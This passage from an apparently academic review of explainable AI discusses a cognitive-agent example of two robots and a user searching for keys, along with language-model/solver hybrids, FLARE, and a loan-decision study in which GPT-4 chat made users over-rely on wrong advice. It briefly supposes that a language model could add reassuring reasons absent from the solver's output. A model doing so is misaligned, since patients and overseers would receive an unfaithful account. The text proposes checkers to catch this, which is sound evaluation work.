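2. The vehicle has a helper, so it puts a joint activity on its agenda. It selects the plan for finding a lost object and checks what the plan requires.
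3. It already has the type of object, but not what the keys look like or where Danny last saw them. It asks him about each in turn.
4. It proposes a search of the apartment to the drone, which has done much of the same reasoning for itself and agrees.
5. They search zone by zone, turning what they see into the same concepts, and report to each other after each zone.
6. The vehicle finds the keys and stops. It reports to the drone that they are north of the couch, and to Danny that they are behind it.

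If Danny wonders why the vehicle asked where he last saw the keys, the panels show him the requirement that led to the question. This account is as faithful as MYCIN's rule trace, because the agent used that requirement. It is also easier to follow, because anyone who has lost something will recognise the plan that the steps belong to. The two reports of the keys' location involve a very small user model, which distinguishes people from robots but not one person from another.

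Nirenburg and colleagues present this as an illustration and did not test it on users, so there is no evidence that Danny would understand the panels or want to read them. The example is also limited to an apartment with one set of keys, which is much simpler than a hospital, where somebody would have to supply all the concepts. They admit that explaining medicine to patients remains hard, because a physician has to judge how much each patient knows, wants to hear and can take in at the time.

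Their claim about generative AI is too strong if it means that such systems can't explain themselves usefully at all, since the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested did help to predict behaviour. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that nobody can yet guarantee that a particular explanation by a language model is faithful, whereas an agent that acts on explicit steps can record and print those steps.

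### Letting a language model do the wording

The agents are hybrids. Their designers use language models for tasks that need no explanation, or where mistakes will not make the agent unreliable, and do not let them make decisions. A solver could also decide the dose while a language model handles the conversation. When the patient types "I thought I was getting better", the language model would translate this into the belief that his heart has calmed down. The solver would find which facts he is missing, as in model reconciliation, and the language model would put them into words he knows.

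This would fill gaps in the earlier systems. Kass and Finin translated users' sentences into logic by hand, and participants in Tang's study had to pick their arguments from a list. But the language model could mistranslate the patient's remark, or add a reassuring reason that isn't in the solver's output. The second error is easier to catch, because a checker can compare the model's wording with the solver's short list of statements. The arrangement also works only if the solver makes the decision. If a neural network chose the dose and the solver found an argument for it afterwards, the patient would get a medically sound argument for the dose but wouldn't learn how it was chosen.

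A language model can also write the logic itself. Cheah and colleagues describe a system called FLARE, in which a language model turns a problem into a program in the logic language Prolog and then simulates running it. Comparing the simulation with a real run of the program exposes steps the model made up. This checks whether the reasoning follows the program, but not whether the program represents the problem correctly.

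*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a different kind of hybrid, in which a language model described the output of ordinary XAI tools. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The other four could also consult five tools, including SHAP, a counterfactual method and a form for changing the applicant's details. One of these groups used a dashboard, one a scripted chat with buttons, one a scripted chat that referred back to the features participants had considered important (in the spirit of Miller's evaluative AI), and one a free conversation with GPT-4, which chose a tool and put its results into words.

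| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Accepting advice that was right (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Keeping a right answer against wrong advice (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how many decisions they got right, and every group would have done better by always following the advice. All four ways of consulting the tools made people more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong, and this effect was significantly stronger with GPT-4 than with the dashboard. People who talked to GPT-4 were also significantly worse than the other three groups with tools at naming the features that mattered most according to SHAP. The paper's abstract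 reports that conversation can improve understanding, but the test of that hypothesis found no support.

He and colleagues suspect that a fluent conversation gives people an illusion of explanatory depth. Their experiment can't confirm the cause, and they added the GPT-4 group after planning the others. A newer language model might also do better. But every group that received reasons got them from the same five tools, so better conversation alone did not make the reasons more useful. A hospital that put a language model in front of its digitalis program would need to test whether cardiologists still caught the wrong doses, as well as asking whether they liked the answers.
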